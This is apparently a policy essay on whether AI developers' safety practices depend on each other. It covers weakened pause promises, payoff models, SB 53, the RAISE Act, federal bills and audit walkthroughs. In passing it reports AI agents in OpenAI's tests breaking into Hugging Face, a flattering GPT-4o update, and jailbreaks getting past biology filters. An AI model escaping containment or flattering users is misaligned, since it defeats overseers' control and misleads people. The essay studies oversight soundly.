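Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a rich company is also likely to train more capable models, and laws tend to cover the largest developers first.

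### Why a working set is hard to copy

Complementarity can explain why a developer with no safety practices doesn't start by adopting just one, but it explains less well why laggards stay behind after a leader has published its methods. The management scholar Jan Rivkin addressed this problem in *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000), using a model in which firms make many decisions and the value of each depends on the others.

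When a firm faces many interdependent decisions, it can't realistically calculate the best combination. Firms that improve one decision at a time soon get stuck with a combination that no single change can improve, even if better combinations exist. Firms that copy a successful rival do badly if they make even small mistakes, because one wrong decision lowers the value of the others.

Suppose a developer copies six practices from a leader and has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If the practices are independent and equally useful, it can expect 90% of the leader's benefit. If all six are necessary, it gets the full benefit only if it makes no mistakes, and the chance of that is 53%. With 25 necessary practices, the chance falls to 7%.

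Dependence between practices could account for a lasting gap between developers, but written safety frameworks have been easy to copy. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. GovAI counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic in all. The skills needed to carry out a framework, such as drawing out a model's full abilities or building a filter that rarely blocks harmless requests, are probably harder to copy.

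Rivkin's copiers also want to match the leader, because the leader makes more money. A developer that sees no profit in safety may not be trying to match the leader's practices. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's framework doesn't name anyone who decides on deployment. This could be a copying mistake, but xAI may have left the decision open on purpose, since it also wrote that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks found by a particular test.

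### How well the explanations fit

Developers' framework scores are mostly spread out. If practices were strong complements and developers had similar costs, the scores should instead split into a high group and a low group. Ten of the twelve overall scores lie between 8% and 24%, with no gap of more than five points between neighbouring scores. Anthropic and OpenAI score nine points above the rest, but even they earn only about a third of the available marks, so they also lack a complete set of practices.

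The Future of Life Institute's grades look more like two groups. Its researcher Sabina Nong told The American Bazaar that the December 2025 edition had "two clusters of companies", with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of five others. The institute's headline was that top performers were widening the gap (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). By July 2026, however, Meta had moved into the gap between them.

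A smooth spread does not rule out complementarity. Practices might form several small sets, each of which a developer adopts whole or not at all. Totals would then be widely spread because developers adopt different numbers of sets. The previous section's correlations, between identifying and analysing risks and between treating and governing them, are consistent with this. The spread is better evidence against one large set adopted all at once.

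There are also few clear cases of a developer adopting several practices at once. Anthropic did so with its safeguards and weight security in May 2025, but its own policy required both, so the timing doesn't show that each made the other more profitable.

A company's resources are a poor guide to its framework's score. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among the richest companies in the world, yet their frameworks score between 16% and 21%, well below those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Resources better explain the scores at the bottom of the table, where Magic and Cohere are much smaller companies. Safety spending might predict scores better than total wealth, but few developers publish comparable figures.

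Exposure explains some of the uneven adoption. The top three companies in the Future of Life Institute's index also train the most capable models. Exposure also explains the timing of some changes within a company, such as Anthropic's stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. It explains differences between companies less well. xAI trains large frontier models but received a failing grade, while G42, which is not known for the most capable models, has the third-best framework score.

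Mistral gives a different reason for its low grade. It told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). That may excuse a lack of monitoring and rollback, but it doesn't excuse a lack of testing before release, and Mistral also got an F for risk assessment.

Adoption falls as the practices become more demanding. Signing a general promise is less demanding than writing a framework, and writing one is less demanding than letting auditors check it. METR reports that twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025, while twelve had published a framework. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of those twelve a score of 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score among the twelve for having an executive risk officer was also 0%.

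The visibility explanation predicts this pattern, but scores based on public documents would show some of it even if companies did just as much in private.

The timing of framework updates is weak evidence that regulation prompted them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all revised their voluntary frameworks in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute connects the recent updates with approaching American and European deadlines. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also appeared a few days before the February 2025 Paris summit, by which the Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks. But the version history in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* shows a new version every seven to nine months since 2024, often enough that updates would regularly fall near some deadline anyway.

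The policies' contents are more convincing evidence of the law's effect than their dates. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. It covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the company's voluntary policy leaves out, so the law seems to be why Anthropic covers them.

Regulation can also weaken voluntary promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that could be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to write "may" instead of "will", so the law could lead to more frameworks with softer wording.

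### Four weakened promises to pause

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training larger models or delay their release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. Version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced that promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

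Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive, speaking to TIME, objected to unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

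The company's announcement gives three further reasons. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak public evidence that other companies should act. Governments had moved slowly and were giving more priority to competitiveness. And one company might be unable to achieve the strictest protections alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future standards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

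Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model able to speed up research dramatically, it must delay as needed to contain the risk for as long as it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until its own protections are as good. Neither promise applies if rivals are close behind and only some of them are careful, which is probably the most likely situation.

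People disagree about how much changed. GovAI points out that the policy had an escape clause from the start. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version, it let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that the change was massive because the old policy read as unconditional. Both can be right, since the clause was in a footnote and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that its promise was firm. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

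Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its requirements depend on rivals. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's first framework allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version still commits the company to halting development of a model at the "Critical" level until adequate safeguards have been specified. But according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

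Google DeepMind once wrote that it would pause further deployment or development if its protections were not ready. The institute's reviewers concluded that the April 2026 version in effect voided this commitment. The company still requires an internal body to accept the remaining risk before an external release, but the reviewers could not tell which body could stop a release that executives wanted.

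In its 2025 framework, Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached the critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. The reviewers judged that Meta, too, has backed away from its pause commitments. Under the April 2026 framework, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, require more protections or approve the model. The framework gives the board no say in deployment decisions.

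### Did the other practices lose their value?

All four companies kept or strengthened other parts of their frameworks when they weakened the promise to pause.

| Developer | Version with the weaker promise | What the company kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | More detailed reports on safeguards |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Existing safeguards and security kept; regular risk reports and published safety goals added |
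| Meta | April 2026 | More detailed analysis of threats; a report for each major release |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Stronger security against misuse; an earlier warning level for dangerous capabilities |

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the last of these, judges the update an improvement overall, mainly because it adds a warning level and strengthens security, but finds the new governance section thin.

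If these practices had been worthless to the companies without a firm promise to pause, the companies would probably have dropped them or at least stopped investing in them. Their continued investment is therefore evidence against the strong version of the bundle claim, as it applies to the practices' value to the companies. It is little evidence of whether the practices reduce harm, because a company may keep publishing risk reports to please regulators even if the reports no longer lead to safer decisions.

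The promise probably supported other practices within Anthropic. The company says its old policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biology and chemistry, because staff knew a launch depended on them. If that pressure has gone, later safeguards may arrive more slowly. Anthropic now relies on published goals that it does not treat as binding. By 2 April 2026 it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, so this is weak evidence that the new arrangement works as well as the old one.

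The promise may also have made evaluation less honest. GovAI argues that a company has a reason not to announce that it has crossed a threshold if doing so could force it to pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. In November, under the new policy, Anthropic announced that it had reached a redefined version of the threshold. This fits GovAI's argument, but the models had also become much more capable in the meantime.

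The promise could thus strengthen safeguards but weaken evaluation. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is unknown whether dropping the promise helps or hurts Anthropic's other practices overall.

One of the institute's reviewers went further, writing that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". In context, this seems to refer to the whole industry's frameworks. Another reviewer complained that all the developers now excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors do not follow similar ones. Neither argued that Anthropic's filters or tests had become less effective. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The effect of the changed wording on other companies is a matter of judgement, though anyone can check the change itself.

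Loss of trust is one way the damage could spread. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes outsiders who now think no developer's safety commitments are worth much. If customers, staff and governments stop rewarding such promises, every developer has less reason to make them, including those that kept theirs.

Weakening a promise to pause also doesn't remove the power to pause. OpenAI weakened its promise in 2025, yet in 2026 it stopped some internal work on GPT-6 Astra and delayed parts of its release. All four companies kept the power to act on a worrying evaluation, so the retreat from those promises is a poor test of whether evaluation depends on the power to delay.

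### When pausing pays only if rivals pause

The dispute over Anthropic's policy is mainly about dependence between firms. A developer's promise to pause may be worth more when rivals make the same promise, even if it has no effect on how well the developer's own filters, tests or security measures work.

Suppose two developers are both close to a dangerous threshold. The numbers are the payoff to one of them.

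| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 60 | 10 |
| Developer continues | 50 | 40 |

If the rival pauses, the developer gains 10 by pausing too. If the rival continues, the developer loses 30 by pausing. The interaction between the two pauses is 60 − 50 − 10 + 40 = 40. Both companies would rather pause together than race, but neither will pause first. It would be enough for each to believe the other's promise to pause.

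Now suppose that continuing while the rival pauses brings in 70 instead of 50, because the developer can take the rival's customers. The interaction is still positive, at 20, but each developer now does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses. A promise to pause is no longer enough, because each would gain by breaking it, so someone has to check and enforce it.

Developers seem to fear the second situation. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support is conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. No company offered to move first or defined what would start or end a pause. Developers that only needed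 reassurance would have less reason to insist on verification.

Antitrust law may be a further obstacle. Felstead lists a joint pause among the ways developers could cooperate on safety, but competitors that agree to limit what they produce risk an antitrust case. Fear of a case could deter them even if the fear is mistaken. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

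Anthropic claims that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, so its argument concerns social as well as private value. The claim is more plausible for some harms than for others. If a rival offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, people who want to build a weapon can use that one, and Anthropic's pause stops few of them. But if Anthropic has the most capable model, they have no equal substitute. A pause would also prevent accidents caused by Anthropic's own model, whatever its rivals did. GovAI adds that stopping would be a credible warning and might persuade governments to act, though it doubted that Anthropic would ever have stopped.

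If a company's safety practices depend on each other, dropping one should lead it to drop or neglect others. If they depend instead on what other companies do, one company's retreat from a practice should lead others to retreat from the same practice. The record from April 2025 to April 2026 looks more like the second case, because four companies weakened the same promise while extending other parts of their frameworks.

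Even so, rivalry may not be the cause. All four companies faced the same political climate, and their models were all approaching the thresholds. A promise to pause barely restricts a company until one of its models is about to cross a threshold. Nearing the thresholds could therefore have led each company to strengthen its safeguards and weaken its promise, even if none of them had watched the others. Meta and Google DeepMind published their new frameworks six to eight weeks after Anthropic's, but they may have begun the work much earlier.

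### Data that could separate the explanations

The most useful record would be a dated history of each developer's safety practices, including those it never published and those it dropped. Researchers would need to match this history with the company's safety budget and the capability of its models at the time to see whether new safeguards tend to come after a rise in capability, after a change at a rival or before a deadline.

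To test complementarity, researchers could use Athey and Stern's remedy, which is to look for an event that made one practice cheaper without directly affecting the others. For example, a government might release an excellent monitoring tool for free. If monitoring and incident response are complements, developers that adopt the tool should then spend more on incident response. A new law is less suitable because it usually changes several requirements at once. California's law, for instance, covers thresholds, protections, governance and a channel for staff to report dangers.

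Internal documents, such as minutes from the meetings where the four companies rewrote their promises, could show whether competitors, legal risk or the difficulty of the tests influenced executives. In its policy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any competitor's better protection that it could introduce at a similar cost. If it does so repeatedly, and soon after each competitor's improvement, that would be some evidence that dependence between firms can raise standards as well as lower them.

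None of these records would show the social value of the practices. Researchers would have to measure how much harm each combination prevents, for example by attacking models with different sets of safeguards. A developer's spending and lost sales could show what the same combinations are worth to the company. Researchers would need both kinds of data to tell whether developers leave out practices because those practices add little protection or because the protection mostly benefits other people.

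## What would dependence between practices mean for regulation?

A legal duty to adopt a safety practice changes a developer's incentives by penalizing it for leaving the practice out. If safety practices depend on each other, the duty can also affect whether the developer adopts practices that the law doesn't mention. A law that covers only some of these practices may therefore achieve much more or much less than you would expect from its text.

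### Requiring one practice of two

Suppose two practices each cost a developer 30, and either one alone brings it a benefit of 10. If the law requires one of them and the developer complies, whether it adds the other depends on how much it would benefit from having both.

| Benefit of having both | Net payoff with neither | Net payoff with one | Net payoff with both | Choice without the law | Choice with the law |
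|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | −20 | −25 | Neither | Only the required practice |
| 50 | 0 | −20 | −10 | Neither | Both |
| 100 | 0 | −20 | 40 | Both, if it compares whole sets | Both |

If each practice costs 30, one alone brings in 10, and both together bring in 50, a developer adopts neither without regulation. If the law requires at least one, the developer loses 20 with one practice but only 10 with both, so it adds the second voluntarily. If both together bring in only 35, the second practice adds 25 but costs 30, so the developer stops at one.

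The practices are complements in every row, with interactions of 15, 30 and 80, but that doesn't guarantee that requiring one will lead developers to adopt the other. The required practice has to raise the value of the other above its cost, which in this example happens when the pair is worth more than 40. Above 60, a developer that picks the best combination will adopt both without a law, though a mandate could still help a developer that changes one practice at a time and is stuck without either.

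The public can gain much more in one of the two lower-value cases than in the other. Suppose one practice prevents 10 units of harm and both together prevent 100, not counting the developer's own benefit. When the pair is worth 50 to the developer, the law prevents 100 units of harm and costs the developer 10. When the pair is worth 35, the same law prevents only 10 units and costs the developer 20, so its cost exceeds its benefit. In that case, requiring both practices would prevent 100 units at a cost of 25.

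A regulator that can require only one practice should not choose one just because it is cheaper. Suppose the joint benefit is still 35, but monitoring costs 45 and incident response costs 15. If the law requires incident response, the developer loses 5 with that alone and 25 with both, so it does not add monitoring. If the law requires monitoring, the developer loses 35 with that alone and 25 with both, so it adds incident response. The interaction between the practices is the same in both cases, but the practice left to the developer costs 45 in the first and 15 in the second.

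When two practices are substitutes, requiring one can lead a developer to drop the other. Suppose filters and refusal training each cost 30, either alone brings in 40, and both together bring in 50. Without a mandate, a developer chooses one and earns 10. If the law requires filters, a developer that relied on refusal training will install filters and drop the refusal training, because using both would result in a loss of 10. If the two practices prevent similar amounts of harm, the law changes which one the developer uses but does little to reduce harm.

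### What the state laws and the EU code cover

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*) and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its framework duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

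The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies either way, and those that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

In the table, "disclosed" means that the law requires a large developer to publish its approach and follow it, but lets the developer decide what that approach contains.

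| Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Required |
| Safeguards | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Required |
| Weight security | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Required |
| Staged release | Absent | Absent | Absent | Suggested as one possible safeguard |
| Incident response | Reports required within 15 days | Reports required within 72 hours | Reports required within 72 hours | Reports required within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
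| Governance | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Required |

The three state laws are similar because lawmakers in New York and Illinois borrowed from California's. New York's may diverge over time. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the state's law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. New York could therefore add detail without passing another law.

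California's framework requirement covers the links between practices as well as the practices themselves. A large developer must describe how it applies protections based on its risk assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and protections when deciding on a release. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry this out. If evaluation and the power to delay a release are complements, these are the links that matter most.

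But a developer can meet the duty with weak connections between its practices. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that state law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A developer that would lose more than the fine by delaying a release has little financial reason to keep its promise, unless it fears several fines or bad publicity.

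Signatories of the EU code go further, promising to proceed with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable and have protections good enough to support that judgement. The code thus requires evaluation, protections and a decision rule together. Each company still defines what level of risk is acceptable, within limits that the EU's AI Office can question.

### Reporting an incident that nobody looked for

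Incident reporting is the one practice that all four sets of rules require outright, and it depends heavily on monitoring. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that monitors poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

A reporting duty can discourage monitoring. Suppose monitoring costs a developer 30 and brings it 35, mostly by catching abuse before it damages the company's reputation. If reporting what it finds costs another 10 in legal work and bad publicity, the developer does better to stop monitoring, even though monitoring and reporting are complements for the public.

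California partly guards against this. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the developer must follow it. Incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so reporting an incident brings less publicity. Smaller companies that train frontier models must report incidents too, but they don't need a framework. The facts they must publish about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, don't include how they look for problems.

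California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves another gap, because it includes theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The law doesn't require a report between the theft and the first harm, when governments could do most to help and police or intelligence agencies might still find the thief. But the EU code requires its signatories to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

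California requires faster reporting when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury: the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York has the same rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The value of these reports depends on whether the authority that receives them can act on them.

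### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had proposed by early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Evaluation | Required safety standard | Power over release |
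|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | By independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | By independent verification organisations | Conditions for a licence | Each advanced model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | By government evaluators inside the companies | Set by the government | Commerce Secretary can block a release |

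The SAFE AI Act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act included similar duties, which varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

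The main thing licensing would add to the state laws is that someone outside the company could stop a release. If evaluation is worth little without the power to delay a release, this is the most important gap to fill. Licensing would also change the developer's payoffs. Under a system like the MONITOR Act's, a developer with good filters and poor security may earn nothing from the model until both are good enough. Measures that partly replace each other in preventing harm can therefore become complements for the developer, because it needs all of them to get approval.

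Licensing gives a company a reason not to find anything alarming, which is the same weakness GovAI saw in Anthropic's old promise to pause. The bills address this by having someone other than the developer do at least part of the testing. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, requiring government evaluators to test models both before the company uses them internally and before release.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. During that period, the government could stop a model but would not have the bill's own evaluations to help it decide when to. Evidence could still come from incident reports under state law, voluntary tests or a whistleblower. But a secretary who can't tell dangerous models from safe ones must either leave the power unused or risk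 stopping the wrong model.

### Rules that bind every developer at once

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. Limits could make evaluation more useful, because long studies like Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological risk would be less likely to be out of date by the time they finish.

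A limit of this kind also deals with dependence between companies, a problem no developer can solve alone. In the earlier example of two developers, pausing was worth 60 to a developer if its rival paused and 10 if its rival continued. Continuing was worth 70 and 40 in the same two cases, so neither developer would pause.

Suppose the law fines a developer 20 for continuing. Continuing while the rival pauses then brings in 50 instead of 70, so a developer that expects its rival to pause will pause too. But a developer that expects its rival to continue will also continue, because it gets 20 after paying the fine and would get only 10 by pausing. A fine above 30 makes pausing the better choice in both cases. A large enough fine therefore works even when developers don't trust each other to obey, provided the regulator can detect violations, but a small one works only when they do.

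Federal law might not reach competitors in other countries. If the rival is abroad and continues, the law leaves the American developer with 10, and the developer will lobby hard against the law. Whether the public is still better off depends on how much of the danger comes from the American developer's model.

California may act before Congress does. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called in November for state powers to limit self-improving AI systems and to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

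### The case for disclosure first

In 2024, California's legislature tried to require more of these practices by passing SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most powerful models test them for safety, keep the ability to shut them down promptly and submit to yearly outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose work led to SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

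In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the experts had recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". The fullest defence of it is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation. Singer and colleagues begin with what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm.

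They propose using the law to gather the missing evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law would let them design their own safety practices but require them to disclose what they do and why. Government bodies would then check the companies' claims, and later laws could require the practices that turn out to work.

The possibility that practices depend on each other strengthens this argument, because legislators then need to know about combinations as well as single practices. SB 53 should produce some of the data that researchers lack. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with its reasons. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Over several years, these documents would form a dated record of which practices each company said it had added,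 changed or dropped.

The law is less helpful for learning which combinations of practices prevent harm. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. Outside researchers could see how many incidents there were, but not whether they happened at developers with good monitoring. The office will have both the incident reports and the published frameworks, so it could compare them to test how well the practices work. Outside researchers could do the same only if the office gave them confidential access.

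Disclosure can also improve practices directly. Suppose that, in the example of two practices that each cost 30, publication lets customers recognise a complete set, which raises its value to the developer by 15. A pair worth 50 is now worth 65, and the developer adopts both with no further law. A pair worth 35 is now worth 50, still too little for a developer that is free to adopt neither. But if the law also requires one of the practices, the developer adds the other. In that case, neither disclosure nor the partial mandate would produce the full set alone, so the two policies are complements.

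*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 insufficient and want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people involved have since taken jobs at organizations with a stake in the outcome. One member of the writing group moved to Anthropic, another joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of the advisers moved to OpenAI. Their preference for leaving the design of practices to companies therefore deserves scrutiny, though the evidence dilemma is real regardless.

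The weakness of starting with disclosure is that a severe accident could happen before the record is long enough to analyse. Lawmakers have also learned things from incidents that they did not learn from the frameworks. Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act after AI agents in OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

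### When the regulator doesn't know the interaction

A regulator may have to decide what to require before anyone has measured whether two practices are complements. The table shows the harm prevented minus the cost for three possible relations between the practices. It assumes that each practice costs 30 and that developers do only what the law requires, and it leaves out the developer's own benefit.

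| Relation | Harm prevented by one | Harm prevented by both | Net gain from requiring one | Net gain from requiring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 10 | 100 | −20 | 40 |
| Independent | 40 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Substitutes | 40 | 50 | 10 | −10 |

Requiring both practices is better unless they are substitutes. If the regulator thinks they are either complements or substitutes, requiring both is better on average when the chance that they are complements exceeds one in four. A regulator who doesn't know how the practices interact therefore has little reason to choose one at random and more reason to find out which ones overlap, because overlap makes requiring both wasteful.

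Whether regulators should require practices together can also differ from pair to pair. Monitoring clearly needs someone to respond, and a test needs someone who can act on the result, so a regulator could justify requiring these pairs together without a large statistical study. It is much less clear how many layers of filters a developer needs, so a regulator could set a level of protection and let the developer choose the layers.

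### Old methods and new models

A law that requires specific methods can keep developers from adopting better ones, and dependence between practices makes this worse. Suppose a developer's current test and filter together prevent 100 units of harm. Combining a new kind of test with the old filter would prevent only 60, but combining it with a new filter would prevent 140. If the law requires the old filter, the developer will keep the old test too, so the rule stops progress in testing as well as filtering.

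SB 53 avoids this by letting developers choose their methods and requiring them to review their frameworks at least once a year. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. No agency has a similar duty to consider whether the list of practices is still right.

A law can require results instead of methods, for example that safeguards withstand a certain amount of expert attack. Developers could then change several practices together. This works only where a good test exists, and some dangers don't have one yet, as shown by the tests of biological risk that left Anthropic in doubt. A law that required developers to pass a weak test would also make that test harder to improve.

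### Smaller developers

Much of the cost of a safety practice is the same for a large company and a small one. A set of practices that costs $10 million a year would take 2% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but 20% if it earns $50 million. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and New York exempts academic institutions altogether.

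The usual compromise is to give smaller developers a shorter list of duties. If the practices are complements, that may be the worst arrangement, because developers pay for some of the practices and the public gets little protection from them. Exempting small developers entirely could do less damage, and so could helping them adopt the missing practices. For example, a government institute that tested their models for free would lower the cost of the whole set.

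Any exemption is safer while the exempt companies' models are much weaker than the leaders'. If a small developer's model becomes nearly as capable, people who want to misuse AI can switch to it, and the large developers' safeguards will prevent less harm. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further legislation. Computing power and revenue are convenient criteria for exemption because a company can check them in advance, but neither measures what a model can do.

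### More duties, more paperwork

A longer list of duties also gives inspectors more to check, and Ontario's experience with surgical checklists shows the risk of relying on reports alone. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to make 90% of developers actually carry out one practice, or 50% carry out each of two, with the rest complying only on paper. As before, one practice prevents 10 units of harm and both together prevent 100.

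If the law requires both practices and compliance with one is independent of compliance with the other, a quarter of developers really have both and half have just one, so the average harm prevented is 25 + 5 = 30. If the law requires only one practice, the average is 9 when developers stop there, but 90 when every developer that really has the first practice also adds the second. A narrow, well-enforced duty can therefore prevent much more harm than a duty to adopt every practice, but only if developers have their own reasons to add the rest. A developer that fakes the required practice gains nothing extra from the other one, so it has no added reason to adopt it.

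California relies partly on employees to reveal such cases. A large developer must give certain staff an anonymous way to report dangers or violations, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter. It may not punish them for going to the state attorney general or a federal authority. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other staff have rights under California's general whistleblower law. The new section also doesn't list outside evaluators among those whom staff may tell, and OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed was partly about contact with an evaluator.

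## What would dependence between practices mean for audits?

An auditor checks a developer's claims and conduct against a standard and reports the result to people who can't check for themselves. If safety practices were independent, auditors could examine each one separately and add up the results. If the practices depend on each other, a developer could pass every separate audit and still prevent little harm, because the findings from one practice don't reach the next.

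Suppose evaluators find 90% of a model's dangerous flaws, and engineers repair 90% of the flaws they hear about. The developer then repairs 81% of dangerous flaws if every report reaches the engineers, but only about 40% if half do. One auditor repeats the evaluations, and another gives the engineers sample flaws to fix. Both would report 90% in either case, because neither tests whether the evaluators' reports reach the engineers.

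OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update reached the public through a similar gap, between the testers' warnings and the managers' decision.

### Following one finding through a company

An auditor can test the links between practices by picking one past finding, such as a new jailbreak that a tester used to get past a model's biology filters, and following it through the company. Financial auditors do the same with single transactions and call it a walkthrough.

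| Stage | What the auditor checks | Sign of a broken link |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The original test log, the model version and the tester's view of how serious the problem was | The report to managers was milder than the log |
| Decision | Who received the report, when, and what they decided | Nobody with power over the release saw it in time |
| Safeguard | Whether the same jailbreak still works on the public version | Engineers repaired only a test version |
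| Follow-up | Whether staff searched past use for the jailbreak, added it to the standard tests and revised the risk assessment | The jailbreak works again on the next model |

The auditor should personally retry the jailbreak, because it may still work even if the record is marked "closed". The auditor should also choose which finding to follow, because a developer would probably offer one that it handled well. Following a single finding gives weak evidence either way. If a developer loses one in five findings, an auditor who follows one at random has a 20% chance of picking a lost finding. If the auditor follows ten at random, the chance of picking at least one lost finding rises to 89%.

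By following findings forward, auditors can't discover flaws that evaluators never noticed, so they also need to work backwards from incidents. For example, an auditor could ask why eleven months of testing and monitoring had not revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

The Belfer Center counted 154 findings without a documented response, and traces would also help to show how many of those had been quietly fixed. But traces show only whether a link works, and a developer could act promptly on every finding while its evaluators looked for the wrong dangers.

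### Auditing the whole company

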